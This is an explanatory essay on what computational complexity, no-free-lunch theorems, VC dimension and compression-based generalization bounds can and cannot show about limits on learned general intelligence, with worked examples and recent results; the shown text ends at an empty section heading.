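# What complexity theory can and cannot say about limits on learned general intelligence

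## What does it mean for a problem to be intractable?

Computational complexity theory studies how the time, memory and data needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets larger. Its central open question, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Complexity theorists call a problem intractable when no algorithm solves it in time bounded by a polynomial in the input size n, such as n^2 or n^3, as opposed to 2^n.

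Researchers have applied complexity theory to artificial intelligence. Some argue that no machine can acquire general intelligence by learning from data, because the learning would take more time or more examples than anyone could ever provide. Others argue that AI cannot keep speeding up its own improvement, because the problems it must solve get harder faster than it gets better at solving them. Either conclusion would matter for forecasts of catastrophe, because many of them assume very fast or very large gains in capability. These arguments use words like "hard" and "intractable", which have narrow technical meanings in complexity theory, and whether the arguments succeed depends a good deal on those meanings.

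### Problems, instances and running time

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of questions, called instances, together with a rule that fixes the right answer to each. Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, give the example of deciding whether a number is prime. Primality is the problem, and whether 667,071 is prime is an instance. An algorithm for a problem must answer every instance correctly. Iris van Rooij (2026), in *Computational complexity for hype immunity*, defines an algorithm as a finite step-by-step procedure that turns any input into the required output when followed "mindlessly", with no gaps for a human to fill.

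Only a family of questions can be intractable in the technical sense; a single yes/no question cannot. Either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" will answer it correctly and instantly, even if nobody knows which.

The standard example is SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses. In 3-SAT each clause has three variables. Here is a small instance:

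(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z) and (x or not y or not z) and (not x or y or not z)

Three variables allow eight assignments of true and false, and each clause rules out exactly one of them. The first clause rules out the assignment in which all three are false. Four assignments remain, including x true with y and z false, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding clauses with the four missing patterns of "not" would rule out the remaining assignments and make the formula unsatisfiable.

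Input size is the length of the written instance, though for 3-SAT theorists usually use the number of variables, n. The obvious algorithm tries all 2^n assignments. Assuming one step per assignment and a billion steps per second, its running time compares with that of an n^3 algorithm as follows.

| Input size n | n^3 steps | 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
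| 50 | 125 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware only slightly increases the input size that the 2^n algorithm can handle. A million is about 2^20, so a million times more compute lets it handle about 20 more variables. In the two weeks it used to need for 50 variables, it can now handle 70. The same speedup lets the n^3 algorithm handle inputs 100 times larger, because 100^3 is a million.

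Using the line between polynomial and exponential time to separate tractable problems from intractable ones is a convention, and it can mislead in both directions. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps is polynomial but useless in practice, while an exponential algorithm that takes 2^(n/50) steps can still handle about 1,000 more units of input when given a million times more compute. Van Rooij also describes a more lenient standard, fixed-parameter tractability, which allows the running time to grow exponentially or faster in some small feature k of the input as long as it stays polynomial in the overall size. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^k × n steps needs about a billion steps when k = 10 and the input has a million items, which takes a computer about a second.

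### P, NP and reductions

P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because checking a proposed assignment takes one pass through the clauses. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P.

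The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a more everyday example of a problem in NP in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The problem, which theorists call Clique, is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group, but there are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and no known algorithm does significantly better than that.

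A reduction translates one problem into another, and it can connect problems that look unrelated, such as 3-SAT and Clique. For the four-clause formula above, we draw a dot for each entry in each clause, twelve dots in all. We join two dots with a line if they are in different clauses and do not contradict each other, as "x" and "not x" would. Any four dots that are all joined to one another pick out one entry per clause without contradiction, and making those entries true satisfies the formula. Any satisfying assignment also gives such a group of four. So a fast algorithm for Clique would also give us a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, which means Clique is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

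To show that a new problem is hard, one translates a known hard problem into it. People sometimes reverse the direction. Translating the new problem into 3-SAT shows only that 3-SAT is at least as hard as the new problem, and the new problem might still be trivial.

In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that every problem in NP reduces to SAT. A problem that every NP problem reduces to is called NP-hard, because it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If it is also in NP, it is NP-complete. 3-SAT and Clique are both NP-complete, along with tens of thousands of others by Fortnow's count. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield polynomial-time algorithms for all of them.

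### What a hardness result covers

All of these definitions concern the worst case. An algorithm runs in polynomial time only if it does so on every input, so a worst-case hardness result means that every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. It does not establish how common those failures are, and it would still hold if an algorithm were fast and correct on 999,999 of every million formulas. Average-case hardness is a stronger property, which means that every efficient algorithm fails on a sizeable share of the inputs drawn from some stated distribution.

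Cryptographers need the stronger property because software picks keys at random, so a cipher that is hard to break only for rare keys would leave most users unprotected. Nobody has proved this property, so cryptographers have to assume it, and such assumptions can turn out to be false. On 30 November, Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *Now It Can Be Told* that Anthropic's AI had found a much faster quantum algorithm for the structured lattice problems behind some of the newest encryption standards. The algorithm's running time is quasipolynomial, meaning that the exponent on n grows slowly as n increases. Its constants are too large for it to be practical for now.

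A lower bound on a problem also differs from the running time of any one algorithm, because it has to cover every algorithm of a stated kind, including those nobody has thought of. Exhaustive search takes 2^n steps on 3-SAT, but that doesn't show that every algorithm must. Similarly, the schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^3 arithmetic operations, but in the late 1960s Volker Strassen brought the exponent down to about 2.81. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in October 2026 that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and on 24 November proved a matching lower bound, which shows that no method can do better.

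Results of this kind are rare. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) notes that no one has proved that general-purpose algorithms for SAT need even slightly more than linear time. Circuits are networks of logic gates with a fixed input length, and according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026), no superlinear lower bound on circuit size is known for any function in NP. Theorists believe the true requirements for these problems are exponential or nearly so, but they have proved little more than that an algorithm must read its input.

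Theorists therefore work with conditional lower bounds, which hold only if some unproved assumption does. The usual assumption is P ≠ NP. A stronger one is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states it as the claim that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) steps, up to a polynomial factor in the formula's length. To use such an assumption, theorists find a reduction from 3-SAT to the target problem that does not make the instances much larger. A fast algorithm for the target would then give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, contradicting the assumption.

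A lower bound that rests on an unproven assumption loses its support if the assumption is refuted. An OpenAI algorithm refuted ETH in October 2026. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) describes the algorithm's running time as still growing faster than every polynomial. Another refuted conjecture held that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero, needs about n^2 steps. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams solved it in n^1.9992. On a list of a million numbers, that saves about one percent before counting overheads, but every lower bound that relied on the conjecture has lost its support.

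### Is P versus NP still open?

Whether P equals NP was still an open question as of 5 December 2026. The closest thing to a breakthrough came in late November, when Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It concerns formulas such as the determinant and the permanent of a matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc. The permanent is the same expression with every minus sign changed to a plus, so here it is ad + bc. The determinant is easy to compute even for large matrices. Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least 2^((log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Since n^k equals 2^(k log n), this bound eventually exceeds every polynomial.

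Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result does not carry over to ordinary algorithms, because circuits that can only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary computation. On 3 December he wrote there that no proof of P ≠ NP would come in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Aaronson had drawn the opposite lesson on 25 November. He had never expected a lower bound on matrix multiplication to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, so he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far.

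Neither forecast deserves much weight. Aaronson calls his a feeling, and Fortnow had admitted a month earlier, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), that he had failed to imagine AI would find proofs so soon. Fortnow's technical point about algebraic circuits is firmer than either prediction.

A proof of P ≠ NP would make every result that assumes only P ≠ NP unconditional. It would not establish average-case hardness, and it might change little in practice, since P ≠ NP is compatible with what Computational Complexity calls "SAT solvers and neural nets that work just fine" on the problems people care about. A proof of P = NP might change just as little if the algorithm were too slow to run.

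### Data and computation in learning

Learning adds a second resource, examples. The usual framework is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner knows a class of rules that contains the unknown rule c. It receives inputs drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution D, each with the label c gives it, and outputs a hypothesis h. The error of h is the probability that h and c disagree on a fresh input from D.

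A class of rules is PAC learnable if some algorithm produces a hypothesis with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a number of examples that depends on ε and δ but not on the rule or the distribution of inputs. This must hold for every rule in the class, every distribution, and every positive ε and δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99 training runs in 100 should produce a hypothesis that is wrong on at most 5 percent of new inputs. Learning is efficient if the running time is also polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the sizes of the inputs and the rule.

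This is also a worst-case standard, because it requires learning to succeed on every distribution. A class may fail it on some contrived distribution and still be learnable on real-world data.

The number of examples a learner needs, its sample complexity, is separate from the amount of computation it needs to learn from them. No computer, however fast, can work out the numbers in one half of a telephone directory from the other half, because the data do not determine them. With a modern cipher, a few pairs of plain and encrypted text usually do determine the 128-bit key, but no known method finds it much faster than trying the 2^128 possible keys.

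### Where a limit could bear on AI

A complexity result could constrain an AI system in three places. It could apply to training, if finding a good model from the data takes too many examples or too much computation. It could apply to the trained model, which performs a limited number of operations before it answers and so cannot compute anything that needs more. Or it could apply to the tasks people set, in which case it limits any solver, human or machine.

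Dean and Naibo treat mathematical discovery as the problem of deciding whether a given statement follows from fixed axioms, which no algorithm can do for all statements. They concluded in 2024 that open questions, such as the Riemann hypothesis, would therefore stay difficult for computers for essentially the same reason as for people. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Their proof doesn't contradict the undecidability theorem, which concerns the whole family of statements, of which the Riemann hypothesis is one instance. But Dean and Naibo also took such classifications as a gauge of what AI would achieve in practice, and for that purpose the theorem was a poor guide.

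Likewise, human-level generality does not require the ability to solve every problem. Learned general intelligence here means a system trained from data that performs at or above human level across most cognitive tasks. People do not solve large instances of Clique either, and a dispatcher planning delivery routes settles for good ones without proving them the shortest. Van Rooij, a skeptic of claims about AI, holds that if cognition is a form of computation, then the functions that human minds compute must all be tractable. If that is right, efficient algorithms for human-level cognition exist, and NP-hardness cannot rule out a machine that runs one, though it remains open whether training can find it.

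## Do no-free-lunch theorems rule out a general learner?

The no-free-lunch theorems, which date from the 1990s, show that every learning method does no better than guessing when its performance is averaged over all possible problems. This seems to rule out a general learner, and *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the theorems among those that limit AI, alongside Gödel's and Turing's. Unlimited computing time would not lift the limit, because it concerns what a learner can infer from the examples it has. The proofs are short and correct, but what they mean for AI depends on the averaging over all possible problems.

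### What the theorems state

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the theorem for supervised learning, in which a learner receives inputs with their correct labels and must then label new inputs. The set of possible inputs is finite, and a target function f gives each input its label. From a training set d, the learner produces a guess at f. Its off-training-set error is the probability that this guess mislabels an input that does not appear in d. If every possible target function counts equally, then for any two learners A and B and any training set d,

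E(error | d, A) = E(error | d, B),

where E stands for the expected value. With two possible labels, both sides equal one half.

A small case shows why. There are eight inputs of three bits, and suppose a learner has seen the labels of five.

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ? | ? | ? |

At least two simple rules fit these labels. Learner A predicts 1 when at least two of the bits are 1, so it labels the three unseen inputs 1, 1, 1. Learner B predicts 1 when the last two bits are both 1, so it labels them 0, 0, 1. The unseen inputs have eight possible labelings.

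| True labels of 101, 110, 111 | Errors by A | Errors by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

The totals have to match because, whatever a learner or a person predicts for 101, four of the eight labelings agree with the prediction and four do not. The same is true for 110 and 111, so each prediction is wrong in half of the labelings. This doesn't depend on the five labels already seen, so it holds for any training set, and the average error rate on the unseen inputs over all 256 possible rules is also one half.

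The theorem requires an error measure that counts each answer as either right or wrong. Under squared error, a learner that always answers 0.5 has an error of 0.25 here, while one that answers 0 or 1 averages 0.5. Wolpert acknowledged that some learners do better than others under such measures, but in this example the lower error comes from hedging, not from knowledge of the unseen labels.

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a companion result about searching for the input x at which a function f is lowest (or highest). The algorithm evaluates f at one point after another, choosing each new point based on the values found so far. For any number of evaluations m and any performance measure Φ based on the values found, the sum of E(Φ | f, m, A) over all possible functions f is the same for every algorithm A. If all functions are equally likely, the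 value at an unvisited point is random and independent of the values already found, so an algorithm that always climbs toward higher values is on average no better at finding the maximum than one that always descends.

This theorem counts evaluations of f and ignores computing time. It also covers only black-box search, in which the algorithm learns about f solely by evaluating it. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch-and-bound methods, for instance, because these exploit the cost of partial solutions. A SAT solver that reads the clauses of a formula is not doing black-box search either.

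### Every learner fails somewhere

A second version of the theorem does not use an average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, state that for any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. They cite a standard textbook form by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David that fits the PAC framework, in which a learner must succeed on every distribution of inputs.

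The proof uses the same argument as the small case. There are 2n equally likely inputs, and the learner gets n examples. These cover at most n different inputs, so at least half remain unseen. Averaged over all possible labelings, the learner's error on the unseen inputs is one half, so its average error over all inputs is at least one quarter. Its expected error must therefore be at least one quarter on some labeling. A second learner that ignores its data and always outputs that labeling makes no errors on it.

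With 100-bit inputs, some labeling will defeat the learner for any n up to 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29 examples. No realistic amount of data is enough to learn an arbitrary rule. A learner can succeed only if it has an inductive bias, meaning a preference for some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. Learners A and B saw the same five labels and differed only in their bias.

But the second version gives no reason to think that the labeling a learner fails on resembles any it will meet in practice. The rival learner that succeeds on that labeling doesn't learn anything either, and succeeds only because someone built the correct labels into it.

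### A world without structure

Counting every target function equally amounts to tossing a coin for the label of each input. Changing one pixel in a photograph of a cat would then give it an unrelated label, and a million labeled photographs would not help a learner label the next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an early critique by Rao and colleagues, who called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". The textbook proof takes its hard labeling from these same random labelings.

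Nearly all of these labelings have no pattern. The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, in some fixed programming language. There are 2^N possible lists of N yes/no labels, but fewer than 2^(N−100) programs shorter than N − 100 bits. So fewer than one list in 2^100 (about 10^30) has a program more than 100 bits shorter than the list itself. By contrast, learner A's rule takes one line of code, and an equally short rule could label inputs of any length.

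*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms and does not claim that all targets are equally likely in the real world. If P(f) is the probability of meeting target f, a learner's expected performance is the sum over all f of P(f) times its performance on f. Expected performance therefore depends on how well the learner's strengths match the targets that are likely to occur.

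He also warns that a learner has an advantage only if it exploits the particular structure of real problems, a point that people who dismiss the theorems often miss. Showing that real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough, because all algorithms still perform equally well when averaged over all possible distributions P(f). His example is cross-validation, the common practice of setting some data aside and choosing whichever method predicts it best. Anti-cross-validation chooses the method that predicts it worst. Nobody would use it, but formally proving that it is the worse choice requires an assumption about the world.

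Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over all distributions repeats the uniform assumption one level up, and that Wolpert is the one who must justify it. They also doubt that a probability distribution over entire learning situations is meaningful.

Wolpert is right that logic alone cannot show that one learner will outperform another. In the eighteenth century, David Hume made a similar point about all reasoning from experience. But human learning and science work without that kind of proof, so the lack of it cannot be a special obstacle for machines.

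### Where a useful bias could come from

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own answer is that many standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules chosen by the user. Empirical risk minimization, for example, picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. Given enough examples and a suitable set of candidates, its choice will be nearly as accurate as the best candidate, whatever distribution the examples come from. Picking the candidate with the most errors has no such guarantee. If the only candidates were the rules of learners A and B, one more label, for input 101, would settle which is right.

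Learning theory's guarantee is relative to the model, meaning the set of candidates the learner chooses from. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, accepts that no model has a justification that holds in every situation. This explains why learning theory is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, but it leaves open whether one model could serve for most of what people do.

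Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a single learner could work well on many kinds of problems. In their view, the problems people care about share much of their structure, and their data have far lower Kolmogorov complexity than random data. Neural networks have a matching simplicity bias, meaning they tend to prefer hypotheses with short descriptions. The paper reports that networks designed for images can compress data from unrelated fields, and that even language models with random, untrained weights favor simple sequences. If the match is that broad, people do not need a separate learner for each kind of problem. The match is an empirical observation, so a mathematical theorem could neither establish nor refute it.

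### Universal prediction and universal search

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff took the preference for simplicity to its limit, with a method for predicting the next bit of any sequence. A simplified version gives every possible program the weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. The programs are written in a language where no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. The method discards the programs whose output disagrees with the bits seen so far, and predicts whichever bit is output next by the remaining programs with the greater total weight.

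Each wrong prediction at least halves the remaining weight, because the programs eliminated for making it held at least half of that weight. After k mistakes, at most 2^(−k) remains. If a program of length ℓ generates the sequence, it is never eliminated, so at least its weight of 2^(−ℓ) remains, and k is at most ℓ. A sequence with a 1,000-bit program can therefore cause at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence is infinite.

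*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses the same idea to derive a classifier that does well on all compressible problems, under assumptions it calls reasonable. Wolpert objects that such work does not refute the theorems, because it assumes a distribution that favors short programs. His logic is correct, but a learner that works whenever the data have a short enough description is still general in an important sense. The main difficulty is that Solomonoff's method is uncomputable, because some programs run forever without printing another bit and no algorithm can identify all of them.

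Leonid Levin's universal search is computable, but it needs a way to check answers. It runs all programs side by side, gives a program of length ℓ a share 2^(−ℓ) of the time, and stops when one of them produces an answer that passes the check. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give the resulting bound as

T_U(x) ≤ 2^(ℓ(A)) × T_A(x).

Here T_A(x) is the time the best specialized solver A takes on instance x, ℓ(A) is the length of A's program in bits, and T_U(x) is the time the universal method takes. The factor 2^(ℓ(A)) does not grow with the instance, so the universal method is within a constant factor of the best solver for every checkable task. The method doesn't make NP-hard problems easy, because it may take exponential time if the best solver does.

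The constant factor can be far too large for any computer to handle. A solver with a 100-bit program, about the length of 12 characters of text, gives a factor of 2^100.

Achille and Soatto see learning as the way to reduce the constant factor. Experience supplies reusable parts, so a new solver needs a shorter description. If its description shrinks from 100 bits to 20, the factor falls to about a million. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the algorithmic information shared by the training data and the solution, which is roughly the number of bits saved in describing one when the other is known. They also prove that this logarithm cannot exceed the Kolmogorov complexity of the process that generated the data. Data from a very simple source could therefore speed up a solver only slightly. This complicates the case for simplicity, because useful training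 data must contain many patterns that a learner can find.

These results cover only tasks whose answers can be checked reliably, such as writing code that passes given tests. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that most real problems also require learning from data what counts as a good answer.

### Powerful predictors must be complex

Shane Legg proved in 2006 that no short computable program can come close to Solomonoff's method, even though the method has a short definition. Suppose a computable predictor p eventually predicts every next bit correctly for all sequences with Kolmogorov complexity up to n. We can then build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what p predicts from the bits before it. A program for this sequence needs only p and a few extra lines, so the sequence's complexity is at most that of p plus a constant. Since p gets every bit wrong, the sequence's complexity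 must be greater than n. The complexity of p must therefore be at least about n.

Legg also proved that, beyond some level of complexity, a given system of axioms cannot prove that any particular predictor is this powerful, even though such predictors exist.

Legg's theorem rules out a small, fixed program that can predict everything, but it does not rule out a short training program that produces a complex predictor by absorbing data. For example, a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can hold up to 16 trillion bits. The sequence that defeats a given predictor is also unusual, because generating it means running the predictor and contradicting it at every step. Weather data is not generated this way, though an opponent with a copy of the model might produce such a sequence.

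### LeCun and Hassabis on "general"

The disagreement over generality became public in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, which is highly specialized. Humans are poor at chess, for example, because they cannot hold a large tree of moves in memory.

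Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that no free lunch forces any finite system to specialize to some degree. By "general" he meant that an architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He wrote that brains and AI foundation models are approximately general in this sense. He also found it remarkable that humans had invented chess.

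In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors replied at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, as being able to adapt to any computable task. They argue that humans have neither, because a brain with finite time and memory can represent only a tiny fraction of possible functions.

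The counting is correct. A device with 10^15 bits of memory has at most 2^(10^15) possible states, far fewer than the 2^(2^60) ways to label all 60-bit inputs, since 2^60 is more than 10^18. But almost all of those labelings have no pattern, and nobody wants to learn them. Hassabis's sense is too weak, because Levin's search can solve any checkable task given enough time but would be useless in practice. Learned general intelligence requires only human-level breadth, which is far less than LeCun's sense requires, but it requires far more efficiency than Hassabis's sense does.

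Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorems to argue for specialized systems. They reason that a finite supply of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. Wolpert's theorem does not involve a limited energy supply, and the argument also assumes that work on one task does not help with another. They note that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share structure.

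They object to defining AGI by human abilities because the word "general" does not fit, but they do not argue that such a system is impossible. They instead propose aiming for an AI that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do.

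## How much data must a general learner see?

A learner that considers only a limited set of rules needs less data than one that must consider every possible rule. Theorists calculate how much less using the VC dimension, a measure that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced around 1970. Modern neural networks learn from far less data than the calculated amount, so the calculation does not prove that large networks cannot learn.

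### VC dimension

The VC dimension of a class of rules, written d, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the inputs are numbers, and each rule answers "yes" inside some interval and "no" outside it. These rules can label 3 and 7 in all four ways.

| Label of 3 | Label of 7 | Interval that does it |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 to 12 |
| yes | no | 2 to 4 |
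| no | yes | 6 to 8 |
| yes | yes | 2 to 8 |

With three numbers this fails, because no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one. So d is 2, even though there are infinitely many intervals. If a rule may use up to k separate intervals, d rises to 2k.

In the PAC framework, a learner must reach error ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever distribution the examples come from. Up to constant factors, the number of examples it needs is

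(d + log(1/δ)) / ε if some rule in the class is perfect, and

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε² if none is.

In the second case, ε is the amount by which the learner's error exceeds the best rule's. With d = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, the formulas give about 100,000 and 10 million examples. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) states both as matching bounds, meaning that no learner can succeed with fewer examples and some learner needs no more. Proving the first match took decades, and Hanneke (2015) closed the last gap in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) covers the cases in between, where the best rule makes a few errors.

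### Why no learner can need fewer

The proof of the lower bound uses a distribution in which most inputs are rare. It takes d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One of them appears with probability 1 − 4ε, and the others share the remaining 4ε equally. A coin toss decides each label. Whatever the outcome, some rule in the class fits all the labels.

Among n examples, about 4εn will be rare inputs. If n is less than (d − 1)/(8ε), this number is less than half of d − 1, so on average more than half of the d − 1 rare inputs remain unseen. By the no-free-lunch argument, the learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong on average, so its expected error is at least 4ε × 1/2 × 1/2 = ε.

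The log(1/δ) term accounts for unlucky samples. Suppose two rules differ on a single input that appears with probability just above ε. A learner that never sees this input cannot tell the rules apart, and the chance of missing it in n examples is about e^(−εn). That chance stays above δ until n reaches about ln(1/δ)/ε.

When no rule is perfect, the same input may carry different labels, and the learner has to find out which label is more common. It takes on the order of 10,000 tosses (1/ε² for ε = 0.01) to tell a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time from one that lands heads 49 percent of the time. Doing this for d inputs takes about d/ε² examples.

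### A billion parameters

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network as a whole computes a piecewise-linear function. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of such a network with W parameters and L layers lies between

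c × W L log(W/L) and C × W L log W

for some constants c and C.

Their proofs include explicit formulas, which we can apply to a billion parameters and 50 layers. The network they construct for the lower bound would have a VC dimension of about 1.5 × 10^11. Their upper bound for an ordinary network with equally wide layers is about 8 × 10^11. The table uses the lower figure and an error of 1 percent.

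| | Number of examples |
|---|---|
| Needed if a perfect rule exists, d/(8ε) | 2 trillion |
| Needed if none does, d/ε², ignoring constants | 1,500 trillion |
| Typical training set for a billion parameters | 20 billion |

The last row counts tokens (words or pieces of words), at a ratio of about 20 per parameter. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio for compute-optimal training, which gets the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation. Text is unpredictable, so the second row applies, and its figure is 75,000 times the size of the real training set. The comparison is rough because the theorem concerns yes/no answers and a simpler design than a language model's, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

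The same reasoning would rule out human learning. A brain has on the order of 10^14 synapses, and an 80-year life lasts only about 2.5 billion seconds.

### What the VC bound leaves out

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors took a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories and replaced the labels with random ones. Ordinary image networks still learned to reproduce the training labels perfectly, but they did no better than chance on new photographs because there was no pattern to learn. With the true labels, the same networks and training method classified most new photographs correctly.

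A guarantee that depends only on what a network can represent has to hold for both sets of labels, so it must allow for the failure on the random ones. The VC bound is such a guarantee. It holds for the worst possible distribution, such as the coin-toss world in the proof, and for every rule in the class, including those that training would never choose. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) points out that some parameter settings fit the training data but still get the test data wrong. Training on real data rarely ends up at such settings because of the network's inductive bias.

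### Guarantees from compression

A more useful bound would depend on the rule that training actually finds. One way to get this is to penalize each rule according to the length of its description. Before seeing any data, give each rule the weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its compressed length in bits, so that the weights add up to at most 1, as in Solomonoff's method. For a single rule chosen in advance, the chance that its error on m independent examples understates its true error by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). If we allow each rule a failure probability of δ times its weight, the total chance of failure is at most δ. Solving for t gives

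true error ≤ training error + √((ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

If a network compresses to a million bits and learns from 100 million examples, its true error is at most about 6 percentage points above its training error, however many parameters it has.

Researchers usually measure a language model's error in bits per token. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives an error of about 15.6 bits per token. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

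Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, treating each document as one example. They trained a highly compressible version of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters. Their bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with a vacuous 70.76 for the ordinary version. But the compression badly damaged the model, which often wrote ungrammatical text.

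In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) then counted each token as an example. This gave them 1.2 trillion examples, so mild compression was enough for a bound. They could use Meta's LLaMA2 models as released, with each parameter rounded to 2 bits. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the features active inside a network and finds around 10^4 of them in models with around 10^9 parameters.

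| Model | Guaranteed bits per token | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, heavily compressed | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters | 6.39 | 14.97 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters (feature count) | 13.60 | 17.97 |

The larger LLaMA2 model has the weaker guarantee because its compressed file is ten times bigger and the data are the same. Finzi and colleagues asked what happens when data grow in proportion to parameters. They tightened the inequality so that the main penalty is proportional to compressed size per token rather than its square root. In their worked example, the true loss is at most 1.8 nats (about 2.6 bits) per token above a training loss of about 2 nats, while random guessing gives a loss of 11. The bound improved with model size on real models.

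Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a much shorter description of a trained model. A student model generates candidate training texts from its own predictions, and a teacher model, which learns from real data, picks the ones the student trains on. Anyone with the same random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the description records only the picks, which take few bits when the two models nearly agree. Compute-optimal models with up to a billion parameters needed about 1 bit per parameter, and the figure fell as the models grew. For a 247-million-parameter model that predicts text one character at a time, the gap between training loss and true loss was guaranteed to be at most 0.26 nats.

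The bound also gets worse when training repeats the same data. With 100 million tokens, it was strongest after about one pass, so repetition is at best a partial substitute for new text.

The token-level guarantees cover contexts from the training data with a freshly drawn next token, but not entirely new contexts. All the guarantees apply only after training, once there is a model to compress, so we cannot use them to predict how much data a new ability will take. They do establish that the number of parameters does not determine how much data a network needs.

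### The curse of dimensionality

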